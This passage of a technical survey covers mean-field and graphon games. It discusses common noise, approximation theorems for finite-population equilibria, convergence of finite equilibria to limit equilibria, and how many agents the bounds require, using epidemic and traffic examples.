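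An agent could also try to influence the others, but its effect on each of them is only of order 1/N. In Lacker and Soret's model it has no influence at all, because the others respond only to their own states and neighbours do not affect how those states move. Caines and Huang allow neighbours to affect how states move. They compare the deviating agent's problem with the limit problem and show that the actual neighbours change its dynamics and costs only slightly. Seeing the others' states does not help the agent in the limit problem, so it can help only slightly in a large finite game.

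All these bounds rely on averaging over many neighbours whose random moves are nearly independent.

### Shocks that hit everyone

A larger population does not average out a shock that affects all agents at once. *Continuous-time q-learning for mean-field control with common noise, part-I* (2026), which studies cooperative agents, distinguishes idiosyncratic noise, which affects only one agent's state, from common noise, which affects the whole population simultaneously. With common noise, agents interact through the distribution of the population conditional on that noise. The population flow is then random even with a continuum of agents. The proof that an agent loses nothing by using a Markovian policy no longer applies, because the agent does not know the flow's path in advance.

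For example, suppose everyone is linked to everyone else and a new variant spreads early on with probability ½. At time 1 of the three-step epidemic, 40% of the population is infected if the variant has spread and 10% if it has not. The expected cost of socialising for a susceptible agent is then 0.64 if the variant has spread and 0.16 if it has not, while distancing costs 0.5. Because susceptible agents are rarer when the variant has spread, the agent can infer from its own state that the probability that it has spread is 0.4. The expected cost of socialising is therefore 0.352, which is less than 0.5, so the best Markovian policy is to socialise.

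An agent who can see the population will distance if the variant has spread and socialise otherwise, at an average cost of 0.296. The gain of 0.056 from doing so is the same for a thousand agents as for a billion. An equilibrium that rules out only profitable Markovian deviations can therefore leave a gain from other deviations that does not shrink as the population grows.

*Non-exchangeable mean field games with moderate interactions and common noise* (Djete, 2026) develops a continuous-time graphon game for this case. A policy there depends on the time, the agent's own state and label, and the current joint distribution of states and labels across the population. The agent's own neighbourhood is not enough, because two populations can give it the same infected mass among its neighbours today and very different masses tomorrow. For instance, the disease will spread faster if it has reached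 the best-connected agents.

An equilibrium still requires optimality and consistency, but the predicted population flow is now random. Djete requires this flow to have the same probability law as the conditional distribution of state and label that the optimal policy generates. The existence proof fixes one path of the common noise, solves the resulting game, and combines the solutions for all paths. The proof works for any measurable graphon, including ones with jumps.

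Agents could in principle observe the common noise instead of the population. Djete shows that if the equilibrium is unique, as it is under a monotonicity condition like the one in the previous section, the history of the common noise determines the whole population flow. If there are several equilibria, the flow can contain further randomness. It can be random even without common noise, although deterministic equilibria also exist in that case.

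In the finite game, Djete constructs approximate equilibria in which each player's policy may depend on the current states of all players, and tests them against deviations that may also use everyone's past. Players can no longer ignore the others' states, because they need to know which path the population has taken.

### Learning to react to the population

Policies that depend on the population distribution are much harder to compute. With two states and ten groups of agents, the distribution consists of ten numbers, the infected share of each group. If we round each share to one of ten levels, there are ten billion possible distributions, and the policy table needs a row for every combination of distribution, time step and the agent's own state. Cui and Koeppl note that solving an earlier graphon game by Vasal and colleagues requires a value function over all possible distributions. They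 consider that approach unsuitable for a general learning method.

Neural networks can replace the table by taking the distribution as an input. Yongacoglu and colleagues credit Perrin and colleagues with an early learning algorithm for such "master policies". *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (2025) uses deep reinforcement learning to train them on different initial distributions. Even without shocks, a Markovian policy remains based on the wrong forecast if the population starts from a different distribution than the one assumed, and this training also addresses that problem. The paper finds that master policies extend naturally to common noise, but that continuous changes in the noise are hard to distinguish in practice. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) studies learning such policies by imitation.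 Neither paper's model places the agents on a graph.

A rough estimate of the population's state may be enough. In the example with the variant, a signal with two values, "high" and "low", would give an agent the full gain of 0.056. Without such a signal, the agent could check on ten randomly chosen people and distance if at least three are infected. This rule would sometimes be wrong, but the agent would still gain 0.032 on average.

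Yongacoglu and colleagues include signals of this kind in their model and call this compressed observability. Each agent sees its own state and one of k categories that summarise the population, so when k = 1 it sees only its own state. One reason they give for this is that it reduces each agent's computation. They also cite a ride-hailing study by Li and colleagues in which drivers relied on local ride information and overall conditions such as weather and congestion. In that study, decentralised learning from these observations outperformed earlier centralised methods.

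Agents in this model learn as if their observations were the full state of an ordinary decision problem. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the values each agent learns converge if everyone's policy stays fixed, whatever the agents observe. The learned values can still be wrong for particular histories. In the two-agent game, a learner who saw only its own state would estimate the loss from socialising as 0.288, which is the correct average but too low for someone who has just recovered.

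They therefore define a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal according to the values the agent has learned. They prove that one exists when agents see either the population distribution or all individual states, and give a decentralised algorithm that reaches it. For compressed signals, their convergence result needs an additional assumption about subjective equilibria.

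## When is a limit equilibrium nearly an equilibrium of the finite game?

A limit equilibrium assigns a policy to every label. To use it in a game with N agents, Cui and Koeppl let agent i copy the policy of label i/N. In the three-step epidemic on the uniform attachment graphon, susceptible agents with labels below 0.504 distance themselves at time 0. With 100 agents, susceptible agents among the first 50 thus distance themselves at time 0, and those among the other 50 socialise. But the agents are connected by an actual graph and their neighbours' states are random, so some agents might gain by switching to another policy. The approximation theorems bound how much they could gain.

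### What Cui and Koeppl prove

Their theorem has four assumptions.

1. The step graphons of the finite graphs converge to W in cut norm, with the agents numbered to match the labels.
2. The rewards and transition probabilities are Lipschitz continuous.
3. The graphon W is Lipschitz continuous, at least within each of finitely many blocks.
4. The equilibrium policies are Lipschitz in the label, apart from finitely many jumps.

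Then for any ε > 0 and p > 0 there is a number N′ such that the copied policies form an (ε, p)-equilibrium in every game with more than N′ agents. In such a game, at least a fraction 1 − p of the agents can gain at most ε by switching to another Markovian policy while everyone else keeps the copied one. The theorem gives no formula for N′.

The three-step epidemic satisfies the fourth assumption because its policies are constant on either side of a single jump. But Cui and Koeppl's existence theorem guarantees only that policies depend measurably on the label, so an equilibrium may not satisfy the assumption. They point out that policies computed by neural networks typically satisfy it, as do profiles with finitely many regimes.

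The numbering of the agents also matters. If we number them in reverse on the uniform attachment graph, the best-connected agents follow the policies meant for the worst-connected. The best-connected agent then socialises at time 0 and could gain about 0.07 on average by distancing. The worst-connected agent distances although it has almost no contacts, and could gain about 0.25 by socialising. These gains do not shrink as the population grows.

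The theorem also holds for an infinite horizon if agents discount future rewards, because late rewards hardly matter. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and ε is 0.1, rewards after the first 57 steps can change the comparison by at most ε/2.

### Five errors in one time step

Cui and Koeppl first show that the whole population stays close to the limit flow even if one agent deviates. They measure closeness with test functions f(s, α), which assign a number between −1 and 1 to each state and label. For example, if f is 1 for infected agents with labels below ½ and 0 otherwise, its population average is the share of such agents in the population. Let eₜ be the largest expected difference, over all test functions, between the average of f at time t in the finite game and in the limit game.

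The step from time t to time t + 1 replaces the ingredients of the finite game with their limit versions one at a time, and each replacement causes an error.

| Error | In the finite game | In the limit game | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Random next states | Their probabilities | 2/√N |
| Graph error | Step graphon W_N | Graphon W | c·‖W_N − W‖∞→₁ |
| Policy error | Copied policies and the deviating agent's policy | Policy of each label | c·(K + 2D + 2)/N |
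| Neighbourhood error | Neighbours' actual states | Neighbours' limit distributions | c·eₜ |
| Carried-over error | Agents' own current states | Their limit distributions | eₜ |

Here c depends on the numbers of states and actions and on how fast the transition probabilities can change. K is the Lipschitz constant of the policies between jumps, and D is the number of jumps. Adding the bounds gives

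eₜ₊₁ ≤ 2/√N + c·‖W_N − W‖∞→₁ + c·(K + 2D + 2)/N + (c + 1)·eₜ.

The initial error e₀ is at most 2/√N, because the initial states are independent. For a fixed number of steps, every eₜ therefore goes to zero as N grows. The factor c + 1 compounds from step to step, so a longer game may need many more agents.

The agents' next moves are independent given their current states, so the random errors largely cancel and sampling noise is small. A shock that hits everyone, such as the new variant in the previous section, would not cancel.

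The bound on the graph error uses convergence in cut norm. Suppose all odd-numbered agents are linked to one another and the even-numbered ones have no links. As the number of agents grows, the step graphon's local averages approach ¼, but it does not converge to the constant ¼ in cut norm. If we used that constant in the limit game, everyone would face an infected mass of 0.125 at time 0 of the epidemic, and nobody would distance. The odd agents actually face 0.25, so half the population could gain about 0.07 each by distancing. Numbering the odd agents first solves the problem, because the step graphons then converge to a graphon with two blocks, and in its equilibrium the odd agents distance.

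The policy error comes from rounding and from the deviating agent. With 100 agents, agent 51 represents the labels from 0.50 to 0.51 and uses the policy for label 0.51, which is to socialise, although the policy for labels between 0.50 and 0.504 is to distance. This mismatch from rounding affects 0.4% of the population. The deviating agent can use any policy but makes up only 1/N of the population.

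Without the assumption on policies, copying can fail completely. In the game with two equal roads on the constant graphon ½, an agent's payoff is 1 minus the mass of neighbours on its road. Suppose all irrational labels choose a road at random and all rational labels take road A. The rational numbers have total length zero, so every label meets a mass of ¼ on each road and is indifferent, which makes this an exact graphon equilibrium. But every label i/N is rational, so in the finite game everybody takes A, and each agent could gain about ½ by moving to B.

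Test functions must depend on the label to control the neighbourhood error. The infected mass around label α is the population average of a test function that equals W(α, β) for an infected agent with label β and 0 for a healthy one. If all such averages are close to their limits at time t, so are the infected masses. Because the transition probabilities are Lipschitz, a small error in the mass causes only a small error in the chance of infection.

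The carried-over error would remain even if every agent faced exactly the limit probabilities, because a population that initially differs slightly from the limit usually continues to do so. The expected value of f after one step is itself a test function of the current state and label, so the bound at time t already covers this error without further assumptions.

### From the population to one agent

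Whether an agent gains by deviating depends on its own neighbourhood, not the population average. Cui and Koeppl therefore compare, in three steps, the actual neighbourhood state distribution of agent i with the one at label i/N in the limit game.

The first step is to keep agent i's actual links and replace its neighbours' states with their limit distributions. The agent's row of the adjacency matrix defines a test function, so the population bound applies. This works for every agent, however unusual its links are.

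They then replace the agent's actual row with the average of the graphon's rows over the labels in the agent's piece of the unit interval. Convergence in cut norm makes the resulting error small only on average over the agents, so this step may have to exclude some agents.

Finally, they replace this average over the piece with the graphon's row at the exact label i/N. If W is Lipschitz, the error is of order 1/N. If W has blocks, the step may also fail for the few agents whose pieces contain a block boundary. The comparison needs some such condition. Without one, we could set W to zero in the row and column of every rational label without changing any cut norm, and the limit game would then treat every agent of the finite game as isolated.

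Once the neighbourhoods are close, the deviating agent's own state has nearly the same distribution in both games. The distributions are equal at time 0. The agent's next state depends on its current state, action and neighbourhood, so Lipschitz transition probabilities keep the difference small. This argument assumes that deviations are Markovian. The bound holds for all such deviations at once, so the set of agents excepted from it does not depend on which policy an agent tries.

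The expected rewards are then close, provided that the reward is Lipschitz. If the reward jumps, they can stay far apart. Suppose that each agent on a complete graph is infected independently with probability 0.5. Each agent chooses between a safe action with reward 0.9 and a risky one with reward 1 if the infected mass is at most 0.5 and 0 otherwise. In the limit game the mass is exactly 0.5, so everyone chooses the risky action. In the finite game the mass is above 0.5 about half the time, so the expected reward of the risky action is only about 0.5. Each agent could gain about 0.4 by switching to the safe action, even in a population of a billion. If the reward fell steeply but continuously, the problem would disappear once the population was large enough.

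The last step compares the copied policy π with a deviation π′. Write Jᵢ for agent i's expected reward in the finite game when the others use the copied policies, and J̄ᵢ for the expected reward at label i/N in the limit game. Then

Jᵢ(π′) − Jᵢ(π) = [Jᵢ(π′) − J̄ᵢ(π′)] + [J̄ᵢ(π′) − J̄ᵢ(π)] + [J̄ᵢ(π) − Jᵢ(π)].

For every agent, each outer bracket is the difference between the same policy's rewards in the two games, so it is less than ε/2 when N is large. The middle bracket is at most zero because π is optimal in the limit game. The gain is therefore less than ε.

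The proof uses the equilibrium property only in the middle bracket, so if an approximately computed policy is within δ of the optimum in the limit game, the gain from deviating in the finite game is less than ε + δ.

### Why some agents must be excepted

If one agent in a complete graph of N agents loses all its links, the graph's step graphon is still within 3/N of the constant graphon 1 in cut norm. The difference between the two graphons never changes sign, so the cut norm is the total missing weight. The missing row and column contribute less than 2/N, and the other agents' absent self-links contribute less than 1/N. But the isolated agent has no neighbours, while in the limit game its neighbourhood is the whole population.

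In the three-step epidemic on the constant graphon 1, susceptible agents distance at times 0 and 1. The isolated agent follows the same policy, although it does not need the protection. It wastes 1 if it starts out susceptible, and 0.5 if it starts out infected and recovers by time 1. On average it could gain 0.55 by never distancing, for any N. Convergence in cut norm alone therefore does not guarantee that every agent's gain from deviating is small.

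The number of exceptions may grow with the population, as long as their share goes to zero. If we isolate a thousand agents in a population of a million, the cut norm of the difference is only about 0.002.

Cui and Koeppl use Markov's inequality to limit the share of exceptions. Suppose that replacing the agents' actual rows with the graphon's rows causes an average error of 0.001 in the infected mass. If more than 2% of the agents had an error above 0.05, they alone would push the average above 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. So at most 2% of the agents, or 200 out of 10,000, can have an error above 0.05. A cut norm of 0.0005 guarantees the average of 0.001.

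With this average error, at most 10% of the agents can have an error above 0.01, and at most 1% can have an error above 0.1. In the epidemic game, an error of 0.05 in the infected mass changes an agent's chance of infection by 0.04. In the three-step version, an infection at time 0 reduces an agent's payoff by 3.6 on average, so this error at time 0 changes the agent's expected payoff by at most about 0.14.

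These percentages are worst cases, and many graphs have far fewer exceptions. In a coin-flip graph with 10,000 agents, where half of those at every label are infected, the chance that any agent's links give it an error above 0.05 is less than 10⁻⁸⁰. The cut norm alone is not enough to establish this, because many small errors can give the same value as a few large ones.

### Can we ignore the exceptions?

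For predictions about the whole population, we can usually ignore a small fraction of agents who behave unexpectedly. Each agent has a weight of 1/N in any other agent's neighbourhood, so unexpected behaviour by 2% of the agents would directly change the infected mass around anyone by at most 0.02. Cui and Koeppl argue that the policies copied from the limit equilibrium therefore remain nearly optimal for the other agents, whatever a small fraction does.

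However, the excepted agents may have a lot to gain by deviating, and they are not a random sample. An example is an Erdős–Rényi graph with link probability 0.1, plus a hub connected to everybody. In the limit game, all agents face an infected mass of 0.05 at time 0, and nobody distances at that level. The hub faces about 0.5 in the finite game and could gain about 0.44 by distancing at times 0 and 1, whatever the population size. A guarantee for 99.9% of the population is of little use if the hub is a nurse and the model is meant to advise nurses.

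Dividing by N assumes that even a hub hardly affects anyone else, as in the earlier star graph. That assumption would be wrong if the agents were banks and the failure of one could bring down hundreds of others, and the exception would then no longer be harmless.

The proof suggests a way to improve the excepted agents' policies, although this is not part of Cui and Koeppl's theorem. Replacing the neighbours' states with their limit distributions is accurate for every agent, including a hub. An excepted agent who knows its neighbours' labels as well as its own can therefore predict its neighbourhood state distribution and compute a best response to it. The isolated agent would socialise and the hub would distance. If only a vanishing share of agents change their policies, the population flow has the same limit, so everyone's policy is nearly optimal among Markovian policies.

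### Covering every agent with large clusters

Caines and Huang prove an approximation theorem that holds for every agent in their continuous-time model, which has a cluster of agents at each vertex. The most any agent can gain by deviating from the limit equilibrium goes to zero as the number of clusters and the size of the smallest cluster go to infinity.

Their proof also goes from the finite game to the limit in stages. They keep the actual graph but replace the other agents' realised states with probability distributions, which makes the agents independent. The error is of order 1/√n, where n is the size of the smallest cluster. They then replace the graph with the graphon and treat the deviating agent as described in the previous section.

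The size of the smallest cluster matters because agents respond to the average of their own cluster. With a thousand cities of 100 people each, the total population is 100,000, but sampling noise within a city is still of order 1/√100 = 0.1. One deviating resident can also shift the city's average by an amount of order 1/100. Adding more cities of the same size would not reduce either effect.

Caines and Huang's theorem covers all agents, but on a smaller class of networks, because its condition on the rows rules out the isolated vertex. If one of M cities has no links to the others while the limit graphon is 1, each of the M entries in its row is off by 1/M. These errors add up to 1 for every M, which violates the condition.

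It also requires the graphon's rows to vary continuously with the label, in the sense that weighted averages over the other labels vary continuously. Each agent's best action must be unique and change gradually with its state. The feedback between the population and its best responses must be weak enough to make the equilibrium map a contraction.

### Weaker conditions when neighbours affect only payoffs

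Lacker and Soret prove three approximation theorems for their continuous-time model. Neighbours affect only rewards in this model, so the agents' states are exactly independent on any graph when everyone uses the copied policies, and errors in the graph do not accumulate over time.

Their most general theorem allows any non-negative, integrable graphon, with no continuity condition. The step graphons must converge in the slightly weaker sense described earlier, where the average error vanishes for each fixed function of the labels. The weights ξᵢⱼ must also satisfy

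(1/N³) Σ ξᵢⱼ² → 0,

with the sum over all pairs of agents. This condition limits the random fluctuations in an average agent's neighbourhood. It always holds for an adjacency matrix of zeros and ones, because the left-hand side is then at most 1/N. If each agent divides by its own degree, the left-hand side is the average of 1/dᵢ. The condition then fails if everyone has four neighbours, since that average stays at ¼.

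Lacker and Soret draw agent i's label at random from its piece of the unit interval instead of using i/N. A random label is irrational with probability 1, so this avoids the problem with rational labels in the game with two equal roads. The agents then all choose a road at random, as nearly all agents do in the limit game.

Under these conditions, the gain from deviating goes to zero on average over the agents and the random labels. Because the rewards are bounded, this is equivalent to a randomly chosen agent with a random label being unlikely to have a large gain. Some agents may still have a large gain, and for some unlikely choices of labels, many agents may.

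A stronger theorem does not depend on a lucky choice of labels. If the rows of the graphon and the probability distribution of the path that an agent's state follows in equilibrium vary continuously with the label, the average gain goes to zero uniformly over almost all choices of labels within the agents' pieces. For large N, almost every such choice therefore gives an (ε, p)-equilibrium.

Lacker and Soret assume that the network is sampled from a bounded graphon in the weighted form described earlier. Then, for almost every sequence of labels, the most that any agent can gain by deviating tends to zero as N grows. This sampling involves no coin flips or arbitrary changes to the graph, so no agent can end up with a row of weights unrelated to its label.

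These results also make precise the earlier observation that normalising can remove the effect of the graph. If the graphon gives every label a total weight of 1, an equilibrium policy of the ordinary mean-field game produces an approximate equilibrium on any sequence of networks that converges to the graphon under the conditions above. For example, if each link in the chessboard graph has weight 2, every agent has a total weight of 1, so all agents can use the ordinary mean-field policy.

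### Comparing the theorems

| Theorem | What neighbours can affect | Condition on the networks | Further conditions | Who has little to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and Koeppl | Rewards and transitions | Convergence in cut norm | Lipschitz rewards and transitions; graphon Lipschitz in blocks; policies with finitely many jumps | All but a fraction p of agents |
| Caines and Huang | Costs and state dynamics | Every row converges; all clusters grow | Continuous graphon rows; unique, gradually changing best actions; weak feedback | Every agent |
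| Lacker and Soret, general | Rewards only | Convergence for each fixed function; small squared weights | Random labels | Agents on average |
| Lacker and Soret, continuous | Rewards only | As in the general theorem | Graphon rows and equilibrium state paths continuous in the label | Agents on average, for almost all label choices |
| Lacker and Soret, sampled | Rewards only | Weights taken directly from the graphon | Bounded graphon | Every agent |

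Amini and colleagues add an approximation result for their discrete-time model, in which neighbours' actions matter as well as their states.

Cui and Koeppl's theorem is the only one in the table that covers the epidemic game on a random graph with one person at each vertex. Caines and Huang's condition on the rows excludes graphs with random links, and Lacker and Soret do not let neighbours change the chance of infection. For a game in which neighbours affect only profits, Lacker and Soret make much weaker assumptions about the graphon and also allow deviations based on everyone's current state. Caines and Huang's theorem suits a network of cities or regions, where each vertex contains a large population.

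## Do the finite game's own equilibria approach the limit, and how many agents are enough?

The approximation theorems show that an equilibrium of the limit game gives an approximate equilibrium of the finite game. They do not show that the finite game's own equilibria approach limit equilibria as N grows. Laurière distinguishes these two claims and notes that the second is generally considered harder, partly because it requires the finite game to have an equilibrium.

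An engineer who programs ten thousand devices needs only the first claim, because she can install the limit policies directly. An economist who uses the limit game to predict how ten thousand firms will behave needs the second, because the firms may have settled on an equilibrium that differs from the limit policies.

### Why the second claim is harder

To prove the first claim, we choose policies that ignore the other agents' states. A proof of the second must cover any equilibrium the agents find. If policies may depend only on the time and the agent's own state, an exact equilibrium may not exist, as in the game with the fugitive. If agents can observe one another's states, they can coordinate in ways that have no counterpart in the limit.

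Suppose N agents each decide whether to help clean a park, and helping lowers an agent's payoff by 0.2. They then see who helped, and each goes either to the park or to a car park. An agent in the park earns the share of agents who are there, and an agent in the car park earns half the share who are there. Everyone follows the same policy, which is to help, then go to the park if everybody helped and to the car park otherwise. If one agent doesn't help, everyone goes to the car park, so that agent saves 0.2 but earns ½ instead of 1. Everyone helping is therefore an equilibrium for every finite N above 2. It is not an equilibrium in the limit game, because the share of helpers there is 100% whatever a single agent does, so an agent can save 0.2 by not helping and everyone still goes to the park.

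Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues (2018), in *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games*, point to two published examples in which the limit game has a unique equilibrium but the finite game has several. One sequence of the finite game's equilibria converges to the limit equilibrium and another does not. They attribute this to the finite set of actions in those examples.

Noise makes such threats much weaker. If each helper's work goes unnoticed with probability 1%, at least one of a thousand helpers will almost certainly look idle. The agents would end up in the car park anyway, so the threat no longer gives anyone a reason to help. They could instead react only when many people look idle, but a single agent has very little influence on whether that happens.

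The policies themselves may also fail to converge. In the game with two equal roads, suppose that N is even and every agent is linked to every other. If the odd-numbered agents take road A and the even-numbered ones take road B, any agent who switches meets slightly more traffic, so this is an exact equilibrium. As N grows, the agent nearest to a given label keeps alternating between A and B. Only the average over a small range of labels converges, to one half on each road. The natural limit is therefore an equilibrium in which the agent at every label chooses at random, although no agent in the finite games does.

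### Both directions on a network

Djete deals with this problem by using relaxed equilibria to prove convergence for a continuous-time game on a network. In a relaxed equilibrium, agents may randomise over actions, and the population flow may itself be random.

Djete's theorem takes a sequence of approximate equilibria, one for each N, in which the average gain from deviating goes to zero. The policies may depend on the whole past of every player. The population flows have a convergent subsequence, and the limit of any convergent subsequence is the flow of a relaxed equilibrium. The average payoff converges as well. The theorem does not require exact equilibria to exist, but it does require noise that acts on every agent's state in every direction.

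In the other direction, Djete constructs approximate equilibria from a limit equilibrium without randomised actions, and their average payoffs converge to the limit equilibrium's payoff. A relaxed equilibrium can be turned into one without randomised actions under a convexity condition on the rewards and the drift. In both directions, only the average gain from deviating has to vanish, as in Lacker and Soret's general theorem.

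The condition on the networks is stronger than convergence in cut norm. Every bounded Lipschitz function of the link weights, including their square, must also converge to the same function of the limit graphon. Coin-flip graphs don't satisfy this condition. They converge to the constant graphon ½, whose square is ¼, but their weights are all 0 or 1, so squaring changes nothing and the squares also converge to ½. The theorem therefore covers weighted networks whose weights themselves converge, and the threshold graphs, but not random graphs whose link probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

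### Convergence when the equilibrium is unique

Neuman and Tuschmann (2025), in *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions*, assume only cut-norm convergence, so their result includes coin-flip graphs. In their game, each player chooses a path of actions over time. The payoff depends on that path, the weighted average of the neighbours' actions, and a random process describing the player's individual circumstances. The other players' paths stay fixed when one player deviates, which rules out threats.

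The limit game has exactly one equilibrium if ℓλ < α. Here α measures how strongly concave the payoff is in the player's own action, ℓ measures how much the neighbours' average changes the marginal payoff of acting, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graphon, which limits how much the network can amplify a pattern of actions. Under the same condition, the finite game also has exactly one equilibrium once N is large enough, and the finite equilibria converge to the equilibrium of the limit game.

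A short calculation gives their bound on the speed. Let d be the root-mean-square distance between the two equilibria, and let M bound the size of the actions. Assume for simplicity that the players' individual circumstances are the same in both games. A player's best action changes by at most ℓ/α for each unit of change in the neighbours' average. That average differs between the games because the neighbours act differently, which contributes at most λd, and because the graph differs from the graphon, which contributes at most M·√(8‖W_N − W‖□). Hence

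d ≤ (ℓ/α)·(λd + M·√(8‖W_N − W‖□)),

and solving for d gives

d ≤ ℓM·√(8‖W_N − W‖□) / (α − ℓλ).

For example, suppose each player chooses an effort a once and receives a(0.6 + ½z) − ½a², where z is the neighbours' total effort divided by N. Then α = 1 and ℓ = ½. On the constant graphon ½ we have λ = ½, and everyone's equilibrium effort is 0.8. A coin-flip graph with 10,000 players has a cut-norm error of at most 0.04, except with negligible probability. With M = 1, the bound on d is about 0.38. The actual distance is about 0.002, because each player's number of links is within about 1% of the average and effort depends only weakly on it.

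The bound improves slowly with N because it depends on the square root of the cut-norm error. For a coin-flip graph, that error falls as 1/√N, so the bound falls as 1/N^¼, and reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many players. For graphs sampled from graphons that are Lipschitz within blocks, Neuman and Tuschmann prove a similar rate, (log N / N)^¼.

The epidemic game, with only two actions, again does not qualify.

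### Three limit equilibria, one finite equilibrium

If the limit game has several equilibria, convergence does not determine which one the finite equilibria approach. Cecchin and colleagues answer this question for a simple game on the complete graph. Each player is in state −1 or 1 and controls the rate at which it switches. Switching at rate a reduces the player's payoff by a²/2 per unit of time. At the final time T, a player in state x receives a reward of m·x, where m is the average state of the others, so players do better if they end up in the majority. This reverses the monotonicity condition, under which agents avoid crowds.

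If T is long enough, the limit game has exactly three equilibria. For T = 2, their equations reduce to

4M³ − 3M = m₀,

where m₀ is the average state at the start and M the average at the end. Suppose 60% of the players start in state 1, so m₀ = 0.2. The three solutions are about 0.90, −0.07 and −0.83. In the first equilibrium, the majority grows to 95%. In the second, the population ends up almost evenly split, with 47% in state 1. In the third, everyone expects the majority to reverse, enough players switch because of this expectation, and only 8% remain in state 1.

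When players see everyone's current state, the finite game has a single symmetric equilibrium for each N. Cecchin and colleagues prove that these equilibria converge to the first of the three solutions. The key step is to show that the majority does not switch states in the finite equilibrium. A switch would rely on players still trusting the forecast while they see most of the others in state 1.

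The other two limit equilibria remain approximate equilibria of the finite game. If 10,000 players all follow the reversal plan without observing one another, the majority does reverse, and a player who deviates alone gains almost nothing. This is consistent with Djete's theorem, which recovers limit equilibria from approximate equilibria of the finite games, not exact ones. An analyst who computes one of the three limit equilibria has therefore found a nearly stable policy profile, but it may not be a good prediction of play in the finite game.

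If the population starts exactly evenly split, Cecchin and colleagues expect it to move to either side with equal probability. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom proved such a result for a related model. The limiting flow there is random even though each player's noise averages out, which shows why the definition of a relaxed equilibrium has to allow random flows. The finite games in that model also do not approach the equilibria with the lowest cost for the players. Nutz, San Martin and Tan studied games in which players decide when to stop, and sorted the limit game's equilibria into those that always arise as limits of finite-game equilibria, those that may, and those that never do.

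### How fast the error bound grows

Cui and Koeppl prove that the population error eₜ, introduced in the previous section, is of order 1/√N if the graphs converge at that rate. They give no rate for the (ε, p)-equilibrium.

A convergence rate can be derived from their proof. If the average error in the agents' neighbourhoods is at most C/√N, then at most a fraction N^(−¼) of the agents can have an error above C·N^(−¼). Both ε and p can therefore shrink like N^(−¼). With 10,000 agents, the guarantee can exclude up to 10% of them.

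The constants in these rates grow with the horizon, because each step of the recursion multiplies the existing error by 1 + |S|²·L, where |S| is the number of states and L the Lipschitz constant of the transition probabilities. The epidemic game has two states and L = 0.8, so the factor is 4.2 per step and 4.2¹⁰, or about 1.7 million, over ten steps.

Each step also adds new sampling noise. On the complete graph, where the other errors are only of order 1/N, the bound after t steps is roughly

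eₜ ≤ (2/√N)·(1 + 4.2 + 4.2² + … + 4.2ᵗ).

The table compares this bound with how a small initial error actually changes in the epidemic when half the agents start infected and nobody distances.

| Steps | Growth of an initial error in the bound | Growth in the epidemic | Agents needed for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.51 | 210,000 |
| 5 | 1,300 | 0.05 | 1.2 billion |
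| 10 | 1.7 million | 0.0006 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

In the epidemic, the error shrinks. An infected share of m becomes m(1.6 − 0.8m) one step later, so a small error in m is multiplied by about 1.6 − 1.6m. This factor is 0.8 when half the population is infected, and it falls to 0.4 as the infected share approaches its steady level of 75%. An excess of infected agents causes more infections, but it also leaves fewer people to infect. The bound does not account for this offsetting effect and adds up the largest possible size of each error. After ten steps with 10,000 agents, the infected share typically differs from its limit by only about 0.005.

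Errors can still grow early in an outbreak. When hardly anyone is infected, each step multiplies an error by close to 1.6, and ten steps at that rate would multiply it by about 110. Whether a modest population is enough therefore depends on whether the dynamics dampen or amplify small imbalances.

### Games that need exponentially many agents

In some games, the exponential growth is real. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, study the complete graph and prove bounds in both directions. Let H be the number of steps, and let L now be the Lipschitz constant of the map that takes the population distribution to the next one under a fixed policy. If everyone uses the limit equilibrium policy, no agent can gain more than a constant times

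H²·(1 − L^H) / ((1 − L)·√N),

or H³/√N if L = 1. For L below 1, doubling the horizon requires about 16 times as many agents for the same guarantee once H is large. For L = 1 it requires 64 times as many. For L above 1, the required number grows exponentially with H.

They then construct a game with six states and two actions in which no better guarantee is possible. Half the agents are expected to start on the left and half on the right. Every two steps, each agent chooses a side again, and its chance of going left rises steeply with the share of agents already there. In the limit game, the split stays exactly even, and the unique equilibrium policy is to choose between the two actions at random.

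With finitely many agents, the initial split is slightly uneven, and the imbalance grows about fivefold every two steps. For 10,000 agents, a typical initial imbalance of 0.5 percentage points grows to 2.5 and then 12.5 points, and after six steps everyone is on the same side. For a million agents, this takes about ten steps. From then on, the limit policy is a poor response to what the population is doing.

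Yardim and colleagues prove that in this game, unless N is at least of order 2^H, every agent can gain an amount proportional to H by deviating. No gain could grow faster with H, since each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. For a horizon of 40 steps, 2^H is about a trillion. The finite game nevertheless has a simple solution when the horizon is long. Under one policy that does not change over time, each agent can gain at most order (log N)/H per step by deviating, but the limit game does not lead to this policy.

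The complete graph is a special case of a dense network, so the same problem affects graphon games. Lipschitz rewards and transitions alone do not guarantee that an N polynomial in the horizon is enough. Allowing exceptions for a small fraction of agents does not help, because every agent in this example can gain by deviating.

Games with discounted rewards and no final step have the same weakness. Yardim and colleagues consider equilibria whose population distribution stays constant over time. If the population map never increases distances, the possible gain is at most of order 1/((1 − γ)³√N), where γ is the discount factor. Without that condition, the gain in some games is at least of order N^(−log₂(1/γ)). For γ = 0.9 the exponent is about −0.15, so halving this lower bound takes about 96 times as many agents, compared with four times as many at the usual rate of 1/√N.

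These are worst cases. If neighbours affect only the rewards, the population map cannot increase distances, and the required N grows only polynomially with the horizon. The road games meet this condition, but epidemics do not.

In a follow-up, *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yardim and He (2024) extend the upper bound to agents who are only approximately interchangeable. They let each agent's transition probabilities differ from the average agent's by up to α, and its rewards by up to β. The bound on the possible gain then has two more terms, proportional to α and βH, that do not shrink as N grows. The bound is polynomial in H if the population map does not increase distances. Otherwise, they write, an exponential dependence on H is generally unavoidable in the worst case, even if all the agents are identical.

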